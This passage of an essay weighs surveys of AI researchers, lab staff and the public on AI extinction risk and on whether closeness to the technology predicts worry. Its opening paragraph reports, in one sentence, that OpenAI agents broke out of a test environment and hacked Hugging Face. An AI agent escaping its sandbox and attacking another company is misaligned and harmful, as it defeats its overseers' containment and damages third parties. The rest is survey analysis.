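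Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that computer security experts, who are close to the failures that have already happened, thought those failures called for tighter oversight, not panic. That July, for example, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The security experts were reasoning from known faults to similar ones, as Jacob Steinhardt's engineers would, while Hubinger was reasoning from machines that did not exist yet. Both could therefore be right about the systems they had in mind.

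### What a greatest worry measures

In the mid-2024 UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3.4% of the answers on researchers' greatest worry were about existential risk, and 4.0% were about alignment and control. These results seem to contradict the picture from inside the labs.

When researchers name their greatest worry about AI, they rank dangers without showing how likely they think any of them is. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but 97 of them expected it to cause mass unemployment and were more troubled by that, only three would name extinction. If another 100 put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand but considered it so terrible that nothing else compared, all 100 would name it, even though they thought it a hundred times less likely.

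The 3.4% is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts median of 5%, but it would also be compatible with a median of 0.1% or 20%. It does show that, without a list to choose from, researchers in 2024 thought far more about how people would use AI than about machines escaping control. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment, but they were also much more likely to think that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

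In the same survey, researchers at companies agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7% versus 4%) or job losses (9% versus 7%) as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK reports that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk. If closeness means working for a company, closer researchers in this survey seemed no more afraid of extinction than others, and may have been less worried overall. In Severin Field's smaller survey, people in industry were also slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But people can think that public worry is overdone and still see a real risk themselves, as the 2022 AI Impacts answers suggested.

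Most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs. If 50 of 1,000 industry respondents worked at frontier labs, and 20% of them named existential risk compared with 3% of the rest, the figure for industry as a whole would be just under 4%, which is hard to distinguish from 3%. A survey like this could easily miss a large difference between frontier labs and everyone else. The survey also took place two years before Coxon resigned, when AI was much less capable, so opinion in industry may have changed since.

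### Whether the closest researchers are less certain

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" and that researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Testing this would require measuring uncertainty and comparing people at different distances from the technology. The UCL team asked respondents how far their job involved AI, which could serve as a measure of distance. Three-quarters answered "mostly", a fifth "somewhat", and about 5% "slightly". But the published results do not compare how uncertain these groups were.

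The team relies instead on the variety of researchers' worries, which doesn't measure how uncertain each researcher is. Ten people who were each completely sure about a different danger would produce a varied list.

Researchers seemed less uncertain than the British public, though the results include no direct measure of uncertainty. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 96% of the researchers said that one outweighed the other or that they were equal, compared with 85% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. When asked whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 5% of researchers said they didn't know, compared with 25% of the British public.

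This doesn't refute Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, the idea that people one step removed from making a technology are more confident in it than its makers. For AI, those people might be investors, or managers who buy it for their companies. The UCL survey had no such group, so it could not test the idea.

Closeness to machine learning practice may affect certainty about separate questions differently. In Field's interviews, frontier lab staff were more confident than academics that AI would automate AI research. But several of the insiders who spoke in 2026 said that nobody had a workable plan for controlling the result. A single measure of how certain people are about AI would mix these two questions together.

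### Researchers and the public

AI researchers as a group are still less worried about AI overall than the public is. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, also found that the 1,013 AI experts surveyed were more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

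These comparisons are about AI in general, and researchers and the public differed mainly over its benefits. Researchers and the British public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, which has little to do with existential risk. So the public's greater worry about AI is not evidence that they fear an AI takeover more than researchers do.

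A single scale from optimism to fear can mislead, because many AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent in this sense, compared with 21% of the public. Many of the warnings from inside the labs in 2026 are ambivalent in the same way. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future.

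By October 2026, most Americans also wanted more caution. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Much of the public now wanted similar things to the most alarmed people at the frontier labs, while the researchers surveyed in 2024 had been comparatively relaxed.

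These results are weak evidence that worry follows MacKenzie's curve, highest at both ends and lowest in the middle, because the groups answered different questions in different years and the lab employees who spoke up were not a random sample. A better test would be to put the AI Impacts question about extinction to random samples of frontier lab staff, researchers at other companies, and academics in the same month. It would also have to separate safety teams from the people who train the models. If pretraining researchers at the labs gave higher probabilities of extinction than academics who expected superintelligence equally soon, closeness would predict concern about the danger itself as well as about its timing.
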